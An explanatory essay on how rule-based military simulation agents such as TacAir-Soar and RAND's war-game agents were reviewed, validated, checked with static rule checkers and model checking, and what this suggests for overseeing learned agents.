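# How rule-based military simulation agents were checked, explained and constrained, and what this offers for overseeing learned agents

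## What were rule-based military simulation agents, and what did overseeing them involve?

Rule-based military simulation agents are computer programs that play pilots, soldiers or commanders in simulated battles and choose their actions by applying if-then rules that people wrote. Defence researchers began building them in the 1980s, largely to give trainees allies and opponents. The best-documented example is TacAir-Soar, a simulated combat pilot that groups at the University of Michigan and the University of Southern California (USC) developed from 1992. Although it flew only simulated aircraft, an officer who meant to train people against it still needed grounds for believing that it flew as a real pilot would, and a way to find out why when it didn't.

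### Why exercises needed simulated people

Fighter pilots use tactical simulators mostly to learn how to deal with other pilots, so the simulators need convincing opponents. The standard automated opponents of the early 1990s were poor substitutes for human pilots. *Intelligent Automated Agents for Flight Training Simulators* (Jones, Tambe and colleagues, 1993), an early report from the TacAir-Soar project, says that trainees soon recognised these opponents and exploited their known weaknesses. Trainees who won this way had mainly practised beating a program instead of fighting a human pilot.

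From 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (for some years called ARPA), funded networks that joined many simulators into one shared battlefield. By the mid-1990s planners wanted exercises with around 50,000 vehicles, aircraft and soldiers, but estimated they could afford only about 1,000 human participants. The rest had to be computer-generated forces, meaning simulated units whose behaviour comes from software.

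Most of the computer-generated forces then available were semi-automated. The software could drive vehicles from point to point in formation or open fire on an enemy, while a human operator made the tactical decisions. For example, to occupy a defensive position on a hill well, a tank platoon has to know where an attack might come from, how to overlap its fire and which folds in the ground will hide it. The software lacked this knowledge, so the operator placed the vehicles one by one. Training an operator took about six months, and at the height of a battle a single operator could easily have too many units to manage.

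An autonomous agent was supposed to remove that burden. It received a briefing, as a human pilot would, and then flew the mission without an operator's help. Ideally, organisers could put either a person or a program into any cockpit in the exercise, and nobody else would need to behave differently. This also changes the oversight problem, because the people who write an autonomous agent's rules make most of the judgements beforehand, whereas a trained person running semi-automated forces sees and makes each tactical decision as it comes up.

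### How TacAir-Soar chose what to do

TacAir-Soar is a set of rules about air combat that runs on Soar, a cognitive architecture. A cognitive architecture is a fixed program that runs an agent's knowledge in a way modelled on human thought. In *Introduction to the Soar Cognitive Architecture* (2022), John Laird, one of Soar's creators, also separates the architecture from the agent's knowledge, and describes the architecture as supplying the fixed computational building blocks from which developers make agents. In TacAir-Soar, the agent's knowledge of its job came as a rule base, meaning its full set of rules.

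The basic unit of action in Soar is the operator. An operator can be as small as switching the radar to another mode or as large as carrying out a whole mission. According to the Soar manual, the design is based on the hypothesis that all deliberate, goal-directed behaviour amounts to selecting operators and applying them to the current situation.

In rough outline, each decision cycle starts with the simulator sending the agent what a pilot could read from the instruments, see through the canopy or hear on the radio. This information arrives as numbers and symbols, so the agent receives the altimeter reading as a number, not a picture of a dial. It goes into working memory, which also holds the agent's current goals and the conclusions it has drawn so far. When developers speak of what an agent "believes", they mean entries in working memory. Every rule whose conditions match the contents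 of working memory then fires. Some of these rules only add conclusions, such as that a certain aircraft is a threat, and Soar withdraws each conclusion once its conditions stop holding. Other rules propose operators, and others rank the proposals, for example by ranking a left turn above a right turn.

A fixed decision procedure, the same in every Soar agent, then picks one operator from the ranking. *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar* (2022) explains that rules fire in parallel, so several operators can be up for consideration at once, but Soar selects only one. Other rules then carry out the chosen operator by changing working memory or sending a command to the aircraft. *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* (2023), which covers agents built around language models, still treats Soar as the canonical example of this kind of loop.

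A rule for committing to an intercept, which in a pilot's vocabulary means deciding to go and engage an enemy aircraft, would read something like this in plain English:

> If the mission is to patrol in defence of an airfield, and this aircraft leads its pair, and the pilot has positively identified a radar contact as an enemy military aircraft, and that contact is approaching the airfield, and no intercept is under way, then propose intercepting that contact.

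Of these conditions, the contact and its course come from the radar. The mission, the aircraft's role and the requirement to identify before engaging come from the briefing. The briefing also sets the "commit criteria", the conditions under which a pilot should go after an enemy. A patrol guarding an airfield might have orders to intercept whatever approaches the field and ignore everything else, because chasing a distant aircraft would leave the field unguarded.

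A retired fighter pilot who has never programmed could read that rule and criticize it, and might say, for example, that it should mention how many missiles are left. Much of the oversight described below depended on experts being able to do this. But the rule only *proposes* an intercept. If an enemy missile is in the air, other rules will propose evading it and rank that higher, so nobody can tell from this rule alone which way the aircraft will turn.

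Suppose Soar selects the intercept. No single command to the aircraft accomplishes it, so Soar sets up a subgoal and continues the cycle there with operators specific to intercepts. In one worked example from the project, the chain runs from executing the mission, to intercepting, to using missiles, to reaching a position from which a missile could hit. To reach that position, the agent needs about 10 kilometres of sideways distance from the enemy's line of flight, which leaves it room to turn back for a second shot. The next operator down is therefore for gaining that distance, and below it is a turn operator, which sends the aircraft a new heading. Once the agent has the distance, the operator for gaining it ends, everything beneath that operator disappears, and an operator for keeping the distance takes over, while the higher goals stay the same.

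New instrument readings can also change the agent's higher-level decisions. Jones and Laird (1997), in *Constraints on the Design of a High-Level Model of Cognition*, give a simplified case in which the agent has chosen a Sidewinder, a short-range missile, and the target then changes course. One rule calculates a new attack heading. Another combines that heading with the current goal and determines that the target is now out of the Sidewinder's range, which might lead a third to propose the longer-range Sparrow instead. A smaller change of course would not have affected the choice of missile.

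TacAir-Soar had around 1,700 rules at the start of 1995, after about two years of team effort. Jones and Laird counted more than 4,500 two years later. At its best-known size, the system had over 5,200 rules, about 450 operators and 130 goals. At a minute per rule, one person could read all the rules in about 87 hours, which is tedious but possible. Working out how the rules act together is much harder, because any rule may fire alongside any others whose conditions hold at the time.

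A learned policy is a mapping from situations to actions, produced by training and usually stored as the weights of a neural network, the numbers that determine the network's output. A developer chooses the training method and the data or reward, but nobody writes down the condition under which the agent commits to an intercept, so there is no written rule to read.

### Who did the work

University researchers developed the core of TacAir-Soar. Laird and Randolph Jones worked at Michigan, and Paul Rosenbloom and Milind Tambe at USC's Information Sciences Institute. Rosenbloom's group later built a parallel system for helicopters. A team at Carnegie Mellon University worked on language, because the pilots had to talk to one another and to controllers by radio. DARPA was the main funder. Defence contractors built ModSAF, the simulator that supplied the aircraft, sensors and weapons, and the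 company Soar Technology later worked to move the agents from the laboratory into military use.

For the early versions, the developers learned about air combat by interviewing former pilots and radar intercept officers, who run the radar from a fighter's back seat. People interviewed for this purpose are called subject-matter experts, and the developers who turn their knowledge into rules are called knowledge engineers. The developers also showed the agents to serving and retired navy pilots at Oceana Naval Air Station in Virginia, and planned to use such pilots' comments both to improve the system and to evaluate it. This was practical because few other people could have judged the flying. It also meant that the rules and the standard for correct behaviour came from much the same community.

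*Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the system was in use at Oceana and at an Air Force laboratory in Arizona by the end of the 1990s. The system had also flown every US fixed-wing aircraft in Synthetic Theater of War 1997, an operational training exercise that ran continuously for 48 hours.

### Verification, validation and accreditation

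Military organisations use a formal procedure of verification, validation and accreditation to decide whether to trust a simulation, and these three terms recur throughout the literature on these agents. The current American version is the US Department of Defense's Instruction 5000.61 (DoD, 2024), which replaced a 2009 text. It defines verification as determining that a model or simulation accurately represents its developer's conceptual description and specifications. Validation is determining how accurately it represents the real world from the perspective of its intended use. Accreditation is the official certification that it is "acceptable for use for a specific purpose". In September 2026, the official index of the department, which now calls itself the Department of War (DoW), still listed the 2024 text as in force, with no changes.

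A simulated pilot can pass verification but fail validation. Suppose the specification calls for 10 kilometres of sideways distance in an intercept, and the rules produce exactly that. The program passes verification, but it fails validation if real crews flying that aircraft use 20. Verification needs only the specification and the program, while validation needs an independent account of what real pilots do. DoD calls this account the *referent*, a codified body of knowledge about the thing being simulated. A referent is fairly easy to find for an aircraft's turning rate, but for a pilot's judgement it is largely doctrine and the opinions of other pilots.

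Validation, by this definition, establishes how accurate a simulation is, whereas accreditation is a decision about whether to accept it for a stated use. DoD requires the statement of use to cover the class of problems the user wants to address, how the user will apply the simulation and what kinds of output it will give. If a training command has accredited an agent to fill out the enemy side in a pilots' exercise, and analysts want to use the same agent to help decide between two missiles, someone has to accredit it again for that purpose. For the exercise, it may be enough that trainees react to the agent as they would to a person, but in the missile study a small bias in when the agent fires could change the result.

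DoD asks for a record of which version people examined, for what use, against which criteria, with what limitations and risks, and who made the decision. Under the present instruction, the Defense Intelligence Agency has final authority over the accuracy of representations of foreign forces, while the heads of the military departments and other DoD components have it for their own. Different authorities would therefore judge a simulated Russian fighter pilot and a simulated US Navy pilot, even if the two shared most of their rules.

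The instruction covers every sort of model, from terrain to medicine, and has no separate requirements for software that imitates human decisions. How much checking an agent gets depends on the importance and risk of its use. This flexibility is sensible for an institution that runs thousands of models, but the instruction does not specify what counts as good evidence that a simulated pilot's decisions are sound.

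### What oversight meant in practice

Overseeing these agents meant reviewing their knowledge, testing their behaviour, getting explanations of their decisions and limiting their actions. The formal procedure applies mainly to the review and the tests. Explanations could support this procedure by showing an evaluator why an agent acted as it did, and limits mattered most during an exercise.

Reviewing an agent's knowledge meant examining its rules, or the tactics behind them, before the agent flew. An expert could judge whether a tactic was right, and a knowledge engineer could look for rules that contradicted each other or could never fire. Of the oversight activities, this one depends most directly on having rules to read.

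The developers tested the agent's behaviour by running it through a range of missions and combat situations while military experts watched. The experts saw changes of course, height and speed, the use of weapons and the radio traffic. Jones and Laird point out that the experts did not see the agent's step-by-step reasoning, and that they judged its behaviour correct if it fitted a plausible plan that a human expert might carry out. This method is called face validation. Researchers also tried to rely less on observers' impressions by comparing behaviour traces, which are time-stamped records of an agent's perceptions, goals and actions.

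After a mission, an instructor or superior debriefs human pilots, asking what happened and why they acted as they did. Participants in an exercise hold an after-action review for the same purpose. Developers wanted simulation agents to answer such questions too, partly so that officers would have more confidence in the agents. An agent needs a memory of its own decisions to answer them, and TacAir-Soar's developers had to add one.

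The agents' actions were limited both by their own rules and by the software around them. The briefing gave each simulated pilot its rules of engagement, such as the requirement to identify an aircraft as hostile before firing, and rules in the rule base applied them. In the surrounding software, an early version of the cockpit interface accepted only 26 types of command, and the simulated aircraft could not turn hard enough to make a human pilot black out, even where the real airframe could have. A badly written rule in the rule base might therefore break the rules of engagement, but it could not override the limit on turning.

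## How did military knowledge get into the rules, and who reviewed it?

TacAir-Soar's developers built up its knowledge of air combat in a cycle. They read manuals for the vocabulary and standard procedures, then asked experts how they would fly a mission and why. They turned the answers into operators and rules, ran the agent in the simulator and showed pilots the result. When the pilots said something was wrong, the developers looked for the faulty or missing rule, corrected or added it, and showed them the agent again.

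The developers needed the demonstrations because pilots describing an intercept in interviews tend to skip steps that seem too obvious to mention. A program must have instructions for every moment of the flight, so the developers had to fill in the missing steps themselves. They admitted that what seemed obvious to them was often not what a pilot would do.

In one of their shortcuts, the simulated radar gave the agent each aircraft's identity. A real radar shows that something is out there and how it is moving, but finding out whose aircraft it is can take longer and may need an electronic query or a call to a controller. Experts noticed the problem because the agents committed to intercepts too quickly. Reading the rule for committing would probably not have exposed it, because a rule that requires positive identification looks correct. The fault was in the information the rule received,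 which met that condition as soon as the contact appeared. The cycle could remove only faults that a watching pilot happened to notice.

### From training manuals to decision modules

This informal approach suited a single team that could consult pilots. For the Army's part of Synthetic Theater of War 1997, several organisations were building simulated commanders that would have to work together, and DARPA hired the contractor Logicon RDA to assemble one body of knowledge for all of them. *Knowledge Acquisition in Support of Artificial Intelligence* (Kleiner and Carey, 1996), written by two retired Army officers on the company's staff, describes how it did this.

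The first agents were meant to command either a company of tanks and mechanised infantry or a company of attack helicopters. Army publications explained in general terms what such a commander must do, but not how he makes decisions. The team therefore started from the Army Training and Evaluation Program, which sets out each type of unit's missions and tasks, and the conditions and standards for performing them. The team took the critical combat tasks from a unit's training plan and wrote a "decision module" for each.

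A module lists the decisions the commander has to make and how they affect one another. It also lists the factors that bear on them under the Army's usual headings: mission, enemy, terrain and weather, troops, and time available. It then covers the information the commander needs, its sources, and the orders or messages he should produce, including their format. The team added a worked example of a mission, from planning through execution to the start of the next mission, to show how the tasks fit together.

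These documents made it possible, in principle, to trace behaviour to doctrine. If a simulated commander halted his company in an odd place, a developer could trace the rule responsible to its module, and the module to a numbered task in an Army manual. A reviewer could also start from the task and find the rules that dealt with it.

Writing the modules was slow. One expert could plan in under half an hour how a battalion would occupy an assembly area, where a unit gathers before an operation. He then needed more than a week to write down the decisions and factors that explained how and why it is done that way.

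Once an expert had finished a module, peers and superiors reviewed it in two and sometimes three rounds, down to individual words. They checked it against doctrine, removed personal anecdotes and looked for ambiguity. Kleiner and Carey worried about anecdotes because an officer's story usually describes what happened in one situation without explaining why, and a programmer who doesn't know the field may program that one solution as the normal way to act. They add that few officers suited the work, partly because most were used to giving orders that nobody questioned.

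Some of the knowledge was not in any manual. The Army listed the tasks that could occur in a mission, but left experienced officers to work out which ones a particular mission required. The team first divided missions into phases by geography, which worked for attacks but not for defence. Phases based on time didn't fit every mission either. The team settled on general stages, such as getting into position, weakening the enemy, carrying out the culminating task and consolidating. A developer would pick the culminating task and work backwards to the tasks that had to come before it. The team had devised this scheme itself, so reviewers could not check it against doctrine as directly as they could check a single task.

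The same Army program supplied the tests. The team drew up a matrix of missions, enemy strengths, terrain, troops and time limits, and sorted the tasks into levels for rating a simulated commander as rudimentary, "apprentice" or competent.

Kleiner and Carey argue that a doctrinal knowledge base helps validation, because there is little question why any item is there or whether it is acceptable. Their argument seems right about acceptance, but weaker as evidence that the knowledge is accurate. Doctrine describes how a commander ought to fight, and real commanders sometimes depart from it. If the training plans provide both the agent's knowledge and the standard for judging it, an agent can pass by following doctrine where an experienced officer would not. The two officers mention colleagues who thought doctrine rigid and backward-looking, and reply that such critics have often neither studied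 nor practised it properly. That reply doesn't address the problem of using the same source to build the agent and to judge it.

The reviewers approved the modules as documents, and developers at other organisations then wrote the software. Most of those developers had not planned for a dialogue between the simulated artillery commander and the commander whose troops the guns were supporting, although neither commander could plan properly without it. The team had to write extra material and run a seminar on the subject.

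### Making the program itself readable

A reviewer who approves a document still depends on someone else to program it faithfully. In the 1980s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that works largely for the US government, tried to shorten that step by writing agents as rules that officers and analysts could read and a computer could run directly. Schwabe (1985) describes these rules in *Knowledge engineering for Rand Strategy Assessment Center military command level models*.

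The agents belonged to an automated war game that RAND was building for the Pentagon's Director of Net Assessment. A Red Agent made the Soviet Union's decisions, a Blue Agent made those of the United States, and a Scenario Agent handled other countries. Paul Davis, who directed the programme, explains the motive in *Rand's Experience in Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Military-Political War Gaming* (1984). He says that games with human players were slow and expensive, and that playing one gave little idea of what would have happened under a different President. With software players, analysts could rerun a crisis with a different Soviet leader ("Ivan") or American one ("Sam").

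RAND demonstrated the first Red Agent in January 1981. The agent represented each situation as a position along fifteen dimensions, such as the place and level of the conflict. Its developers had prescribed actions for a fairly small number of situations, and it took the action prescribed for the nearest one. It made plausible decisions quickly, but it was not readable, and Davis calls it essentially a black box. By contrast, the early Scenario Agent used ROSIE, a RAND language whose rules resemble stylised English. One of its rules was roughly that if the Strait of Hormuz is blocked and a country depends on it economically, that country faces an indirectly serious threat.

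ROSIE was slow. The Scenario Agent's main decision function took ten minutes to run in it, but less than half a second after RAND's programmers rewrote the function in the first version of a new language, RAND-ABEL. Shapiro, Hall and colleagues (1985) reported in *The RAND-ABEL Programming Language* that the computer could also interpret an English-looking rule in a subtly different way from a person reading it. The prose also made it hard to see whether the rules covered every case.

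RAND-ABEL's designers called the language "self-documenting" and avoided the common description "English-like". They meant that someone who knew English and the subject should be able to read a program and understand it, though writing one required learning a strict syntax. The designers report that military officers interrupted demonstrations to read the logic that defined an agent and recommend changes to it. This is the designers' own anecdote, but it is evidence that at least some officers could follow and criticise part of an agent without first learning to program.

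Following a whole agent was harder. When Davis reviewed long series of if-then statements, he found each one clear enough but could not grasp them together, and his review showed that important cases were missing. He later complained of colleagues' attachment to natural-language techniques that were "transparent line-by-line but opaque as a whole". His trouble with these reviews led the team to put decision tables into the language. For the airfield patrol described in the previous section, a simplified table of this kind might look as follows:

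| Contact identified as hostile? | Approaching the airfield? | Intercept already under way? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | intercept it |
| yes | yes | yes | continue the present intercept |
| yes | no | either | keep patrolling |
| no | either | either | identify it first |

Three yes-or-no conditions give eight combinations, and these four rows cover all of them. If the third row were missing, a reader could see fairly easily that the agent had no instruction for a hostile aircraft flying away. The same omission is much harder to spot among rules scattered over several pages. But a reviewer has to read the rows in order, because the computer works down a RAND-ABEL decision table and acts on the first row that fits. RAND also had its agents warn the user when they had only very general guidance for a situation.

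Shapiro and colleagues had hoped the tables would make the agents fully transparent, but conceded that parts of the agents still looked too much like computer programs, with nested conditions, loops and pages of declarations. The language also ignored indentation, so a line that appeared to apply in every case might run only when an earlier condition held. The designers found the language harder to learn than they had expected, and suspected that some of the remaining difficulty came from the complexity of what they were simulating. Five years later, Davis (1990) wrote *An Analyst's Primer for the RAND/ABEL Programming Language* to teach people to read and modify the programs' substantive logic. The intended reader already knew the subject, could build models and had at least modest programming skills, which many of the officers at a demonstration would not have had.

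### Reviewing rules when nobody is an expert

RAND also had no experienced practitioners to consult. TacAir-Soar's developers could ask a navy pilot how to fly an intercept, but as Davis pointed out, nobody had fought a nuclear war, or a modern war between NATO and the Warsaw Pact. Davis (1988), in *Applying Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Strategic-Level Gaming and Simulation*, describes the field as having no acknowledged experts or experimental data. Analysts with a deep interest in the subject therefore learned the techniques and became the knowledge engineers themselves, rather than having a knowledge engineer draw rules out of an expert. Computer scientists helped with the programming.

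To keep an agent's decisions consistent, the rule writers first described the leader it represented, using a checklist of attributes such as whether this version of Ivan, the simulated Soviet leader, was adventurous. They then tried to write rules that fit that description. A reviewer could judge whether a rule suited an adventurous Ivan, but could not know whether a real Soviet leader would be adventurous.

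Readable rules were useful even when no one could say whether an assumption was true, because people could find the assumption, change it and see how much a conclusion depended on it. Davis and Winnefeld (1983), in *The RAND Strategy Assessment Center*, aimed to make the system's behaviour rules and other key assumptions visible and adjustable. Davis (1989), in *Some Lessons Learned from Building Red Agents*, gives the example of Soviet strategy in central Europe. Most combat simulations left the strategy buried in the databases that drove them, whereas RAND's analysts could compare several strategies and found that the choice was critical to the analysis.

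### Experts as authors

Experts who could read rules might also be able to write them, so that a knowledge engineer would no longer have to interpret what they said. DARPA pursued this idea in the early 2000s through its Rapid Knowledge Formation programme. One of the tools it produced was KRAKEN, which Cycorp built for experts with no training in logic. *KRAKEN* (Matthews, 2004), the project's final report, describes yearly evaluations. In the second, experts were given a sketching tool and asked to write rules for criticising military courses of action, which are outlines of how a unit might accomplish its mission. A rule might flag a plan that leaves a flank exposed.

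Pool, Murray and colleagues (2003), in *Evaluating Expert-authored Rules for Military Reasoning*, assessed the rule bases from this large experiment. They measured how well the rules critiqued courses of action and, separately, how well they represented knowledge. A rule can do well on the first measure and poorly on the second. For example, a rule that detects an exposed flank only in the plan its author was looking at may produce the right criticism during the test but be useless for the next plan. Pool and colleagues found both strengths and weaknesses in the tools.

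The experts found the work hard. Russ (2003), in *Rule Induction for Knowledge Acquisition in RKF*, reports that those using KRAKEN entered only about five to seven rules each during the evaluation period. Rules differ greatly in size, so this count is hard to compare directly with TacAir-Soar's 5,200, but at that rate experts would not soon have replaced knowledge engineers on a large agent.

In the following year's evaluation, on analysing terrain, some problems still needed an engineer's attention. Matthews lists entries that had to be merged by hand, queries that did not work as written, and confusion between types and instances. An officer who writes "the bridge" may mean one particular bridge or bridges in general, and a colleague will usually know which. A logical rule has to specify which, and a wrong choice can make the rule apply to everything or to almost nothing.

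Russ proposed asking experts for examples and having software derive the rules from them, arguing that people find it easier to describe an example than to write a rule. An expert could still read and correct the rules. But the software would have chosen the conditions because they fitted the examples, so a reviewer would have no author to ask why a condition was there.

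## How were rules checked for errors without running the agent?

A reader can find some faults in a rule base without knowing anything about air combat. If one rule calls for a pilot to attack and another calls for him to hold fire in the same situation, either a rule is wrong or the system needs some other way to choose between them. From the early 1980s, programmers wrote tools, usually called static checkers, that searched for such faults by comparing the rules with one another, without running the agent.

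In *Validation of Knowledge-Based Systems*, the computer scientist Alun Preece traces this work to a program that Stanford researchers wrote in 1982 to check ONCOCIN, a system that advised doctors on cancer treatment. Preece later built his own checker. He and others mostly checked expert systems, which apply rules to problems such as diagnosing faulty equipment, so most of the evidence about how well checking works comes from outside the military.

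### What the checkers looked for

The tools used different names for the faults, but Preece, Shinghal and Batarekh (1992), in *Principles and practice in verifying rule-based systems*, put the main ones on a common logical footing. In plain terms:

- A rule is redundant if removing it would never change the agent's conclusions.
- A rule is subsumed, which is one way of being redundant, if another rule reaches the same conclusion from fewer conditions.
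- Rules conflict if some possible situation leads them to incompatible conclusions.
- Rules are circular if a conclusion depends on itself. One rule might classify a contact as a threat because it is hostile, and another might classify it as hostile because it is a threat.
- A conclusion is unreachable if no possible input leads to it. This can happen because a rule has conditions that never hold together, or because someone misspelt a name.
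- There is a gap if no rule covers some possible situation.

A small example contains several of these faults. Suppose a simulated pilot's decision to attack depends on whether the target is hostile, whether it is in range and whether the rules of engagement permit an attack. A developer has written three rules:

- R1: if the target is hostile and in range, commit to the attack.
- R2: if the target is hostile and in range, and the rules of engagement permit it, commit to the attack.
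- R3: if the rules of engagement do not permit it, hold.

Three yes-or-no conditions give eight situations:

| Hostile? | In range? | Permitted? | Rules that fire | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | R1, R2 | commit |
| yes | yes | no | R1, R3 | conflict |
| yes | no | yes | none | gap |
| yes | no | no | R3 | hold |
| no | yes | yes | none | gap |
| no | yes | no | R3 | hold |
| no | no | yes | none | gap |
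| no | no | no | R3 | hold |

The conflict arises when the pilot has a hostile target in range but no permission to attack it, which is exactly the situation rules of engagement are meant to cover.

R2 never makes a difference, because R1 fires whenever R2 does and reaches the same conclusion. A checker would therefore report R2 as subsumed. But if the developer deleted R2, the agent would lose its only correct rule for attacking. The fault is in R1, which lacks the permission test. Adding the test makes R1 identical to R2, so the developer can then delete either one. It also removes the conflict.

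In each of the three gaps, the rules of engagement permit an attack, but no hostile target is in range. If the target is friendly, doing nothing is probably right. If it is hostile but too far away, the pilot should presumably close the distance, and someone needs to write a rule for that. A checker reports both cases the same way.

R1 is missing a condition, which UT Austin's *Rule Subsumption* describes as a common programming error. The paper gives an example from SACON, an expert system for structural analysis. One of SACON's rules about fatigue lacked a condition on how many times the load would be applied, so it subsumed three correct rules.

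For this reason, Preece and Shinghal's *Foundation and Application of Knowledge Base Verification* calls such findings anomalies, meaning symptoms of probable errors, and leaves the diagnosis to the developer. Some anomalies are harmless. In Soar, R1 and R3 would each propose an operator, and another rule could rank holding above committing. The agent would then behave correctly, but a checker that ignored the ranking would still report a conflict. TacAir-Soar's rules for intercepting an enemy and for evading a missile conflict in this sense by design.

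### How they avoided trying every situation

TacAir-Soar had over 200 inputs. Even if each were only a yes or no, there would be 2^200 possible situations, or about 1.6 × 10^60. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need roughly 5 × 10^43 years. Many combinations could never occur in flight, but many of the inputs were numbers, such as altitude, with far more than two possible values.

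Programs checked for errors by comparing rules instead of situations. A rule specifies a few conditions and applies whatever the other inputs are. To establish that R1 subsumes R2, a program only has to check that they have the same conclusion and that all of R1's conditions appear in R2. Adding another 197 inputs to the agent would not make that comparison any harder.

CHECK, from the defence contractor Lockheed, was one of the first tools of this kind. *Checking a Knowledge-Based System for Consistency and Completeness* (Nguyen, Perkins and colleagues, 1987) describes how it searched for redundant, subsumed and conflicting rules, circular chains and unnecessary conditions. A condition is unnecessary if, for example, one rule commits to fast targets and an otherwise identical rule commits to slow ones, since speed then makes no difference. CHECK also looked for signs of missing knowledge,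 such as a permitted value that no rule mentions, a condition that nothing can satisfy or a conclusion that nothing can reach, and it charted which rules depended on which.

A computer can easily compare every pair of rules, even the 13.5 million or so pairs in TacAir-Soar's 5,200 rules. But some faults appear only along a chain of rules. In DISPLAN, a health-care planning system that the UK health service used, one rule set "going home" to "no" for a homeless patient, and another set every item on a list of home assessments to "irrelevant" for the same patient. Each rule looks sensible by itself, but they conflict because "going home" was on the list by default. A person would have to look beyond the two rules to discover that.

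COVER, which Preece and colleagues developed at Concordia University in Montreal with Bell Canada, could find faults of this sort. It worked in three stages, starting with the one that needed the least computation. The first stage, which its developers called integrity checks, looked up each condition and conclusion in a set of tables to find conditions that nothing supplied and conclusions that nothing used, in time proportional to the number of rules. COVER then compared pairs of rules. Finally, it worked backwards from each possible output of the system being checked to find every set of inputs that would produce it, and compared those sets as if they were the conditions of single rules.

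The last stage can become very slow. The number of paths through a rule base is roughly b^d, where b is the average number of branches at each step and d is the average chain length. For MYCIN, a medical expert system, b was 5.5 and d was 4, which gives about 900 paths. With chains of ten rules, the same branching would give about 25 million. Preece and Shinghal found that the chains in the real systems they checked were short, so the full check was feasible.

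KB-Reducer, a checker from AT&T's Bell Laboratories, did a similar analysis but worked forwards from the inputs. Each input could be true, false or left out, so in the worst case it had to consider 3^n combinations for n inputs, or about 850 billion for 25 inputs. Its developer, Allen Ginsberg, argued that the worst case would hardly ever occur, because someone would have to write rules that distinguished all those combinations. This seems right for hand-written rules. In one test, KB-Reducer considered about 35,000 combinations and took ten hours of processor time to check 570 rules.

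Gaps are harder to find, because there is no rule to start from. COVER tried only combinations of inputs that existing rules or chains connected. It tried small combinations first, so if it found that no rule covered friendly targets, it did not also report friendly targets at night, at low altitude and so on. Limiting the search to connected inputs meant that COVER relied on the developer's own idea of what was relevant. For example, a pilot might think that the decision to intercept should depend on how many missiles are left. If no rule or chain connected missiles with intercepts, COVER would not look for the missing condition.

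### What they found in real rule bases

Preece and Shinghal ran COVER on five systems whose developers considered them finished. The developers had tested all five and delivered them to users, and three were in operational use, but COVER still found errors. Preece's *Building the Right System Right* gives the counts for four of the systems. They include 40 conflicts and 17 gaps in DISPLAN, whose knowledge base had 405 rules or similar objects, and ten redundancies in a NASA system of 170 objects.

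The NASA system diagnosed faults in the Manned Maneuvering Unit, a jet-propelled backpack for astronauts. One rule was meant to detect when the automatic attitude hold, which keeps the astronaut from turning, had failed to correct a roll. The developer had typed "off" instead of "on" for the attitude hold, so the rule required it to be off while the gyro was on. The system's constraints ruled out that combination, so the rule could never fire. A checker finds this contradiction immediately, but an engineer could run many tests without noticing that the diagnosis never appears.

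Loops, gaps and subsumed rules often turned out to be harmless. Some loops were deliberate, some gaps were situations in which the system was supposed to do nothing, and some subsumed rules were intentional. A Bell Canada system for diagnosing telephone equipment had a specific rule followed by a more general one, and always used the first that fitted, much as a reader has to work down a RAND-ABEL decision table. It gave the right answer only because the rules were in that order, but nobody had written the order down as a requirement, so a later developer could have broken the system by moving a rule.

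The integrity checks were the most useful because they took little effort to run and most of the problems they flagged were real errors. They also scale best, which helps anyone with a very large rule base.

### How many faults they missed

Researchers measure what a checker misses by planting known faults in a working rule base and counting how many it finds. Preece's *Evaluating Verification and Validation Methods in Knowledge Engineering* found only five studies of how well these methods worked, and not all of them used planted faults. The studies involved different tools and systems, so their results are hard to combine.

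One of them is directly relevant to the kind of expert review that Kleiner and Carey organised. The contractor SAIC planted faults in two expert systems for the nuclear power industry, then asked developers and subject-matter experts to find them. Groups with a checker found almost twice as many faults as groups that only read the rules, took 18% less time, and reported half as many nonexistent faults. But the groups using VERITE, an improved version of COVER, still found only 59% of the planted faults.

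Preece, Talbot and Vignollet, in *Evaluation of Verification Tools for Knowledge-Based Systems*, planted about 25 faults in each of three copies of a 207-rule system for supervising satellite batteries. They used one tool to look for conflicts and redundancy, another to look for gaps, and a third to generate test cases. Together the tools exposed at least 61% of the faults in each copy. The tool for conflicts and redundancy found at least 35% by itself. A person needed about two hours to review its reports on each copy, compared with two days for the test results. The tool for gaps was particularly good at detecting deleted rules.

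None of the three was good at finding wrong numbers, which would be a serious weakness for TacAir-Soar. If a developer entered a sideways distance of 1 kilometre instead of 10, the rule would still fire, no other rule would contradict it, and the agent would fly a bad intercept.

Testing found many more faults than checking the rules without running them in a University of Minnesota study, where researchers planted faults in a 41-rule system for making computer chips. A basic checker found 27% of the faults introduced at the design stage, while tests based on the system's requirements found 92%. But the checker could only compare pairs of rules, and the system was small enough to test exhaustively, which would be impossible for a simulated pilot.

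A more basic limit is that a rule base can be consistent and still contain the wrong tactics. Suppose the developer corrects R1, fills the three gaps and then swaps "hostile" and "friendly" in every rule. The agent now attacks its own side, but a checker would report no errors because no rules conflict, none is redundant and every situation has a matching rule. A checker would also have missed the simulated radar that identified aircraft too easily, since the rule that used its information was sound. As Preece points out, these tools inspect the form of the rules and contain no information about the real world.

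Static checking therefore cannot replace validation. It also covers only part of verification as DoD defines it, because it compares the rules with one another and not with a specification of what the agent should do.

### Proving what an agent can never do

Static checkers also treat rules as timeless statements, although an agent's rules act in sequence. Preece warns that this makes anomaly checks less effective for rule languages like OPS5, an older language that strongly influenced Soar.

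Suppose the developer has removed R1, and R2 has correctly fired, so the agent has committed to a permitted attack. A controller then withdraws permission. Changes an operator makes to Soar's working memory stay until something removes them, so if the developer forgot to write a rule that cancels the commitment, the agent might still launch a missile. Comparing R2 and R3 would not reveal the problem, because they can never fire in the same situation.

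Model checking can find such sequences. An engineer describes the agent and its surroundings as a set of states and the possible steps between them. The engineer also specifies a property, for example that the agent never launches a missile without permission. A program then explores every state the model can reach. If it finds a state that violates the property, it reports the steps that led there. If it finds none by the end of the search, the property holds for the model.

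*Formal Assurance for Cognitive Architecture Based Autonomous Agent* applies this idea to Soar by translating agents into models for Uppaal, a model checker. Broadly, working memory becomes the model's variables, a rule's conditions determine when a step can occur, and its actions change the variables. The translation also has to reproduce Soar's decision cycle, or the model will take steps in an order the real agent never would. Because Uppaal models include clocks, an engineer could also check whether the agent always breaks off within two seconds of losing permission.

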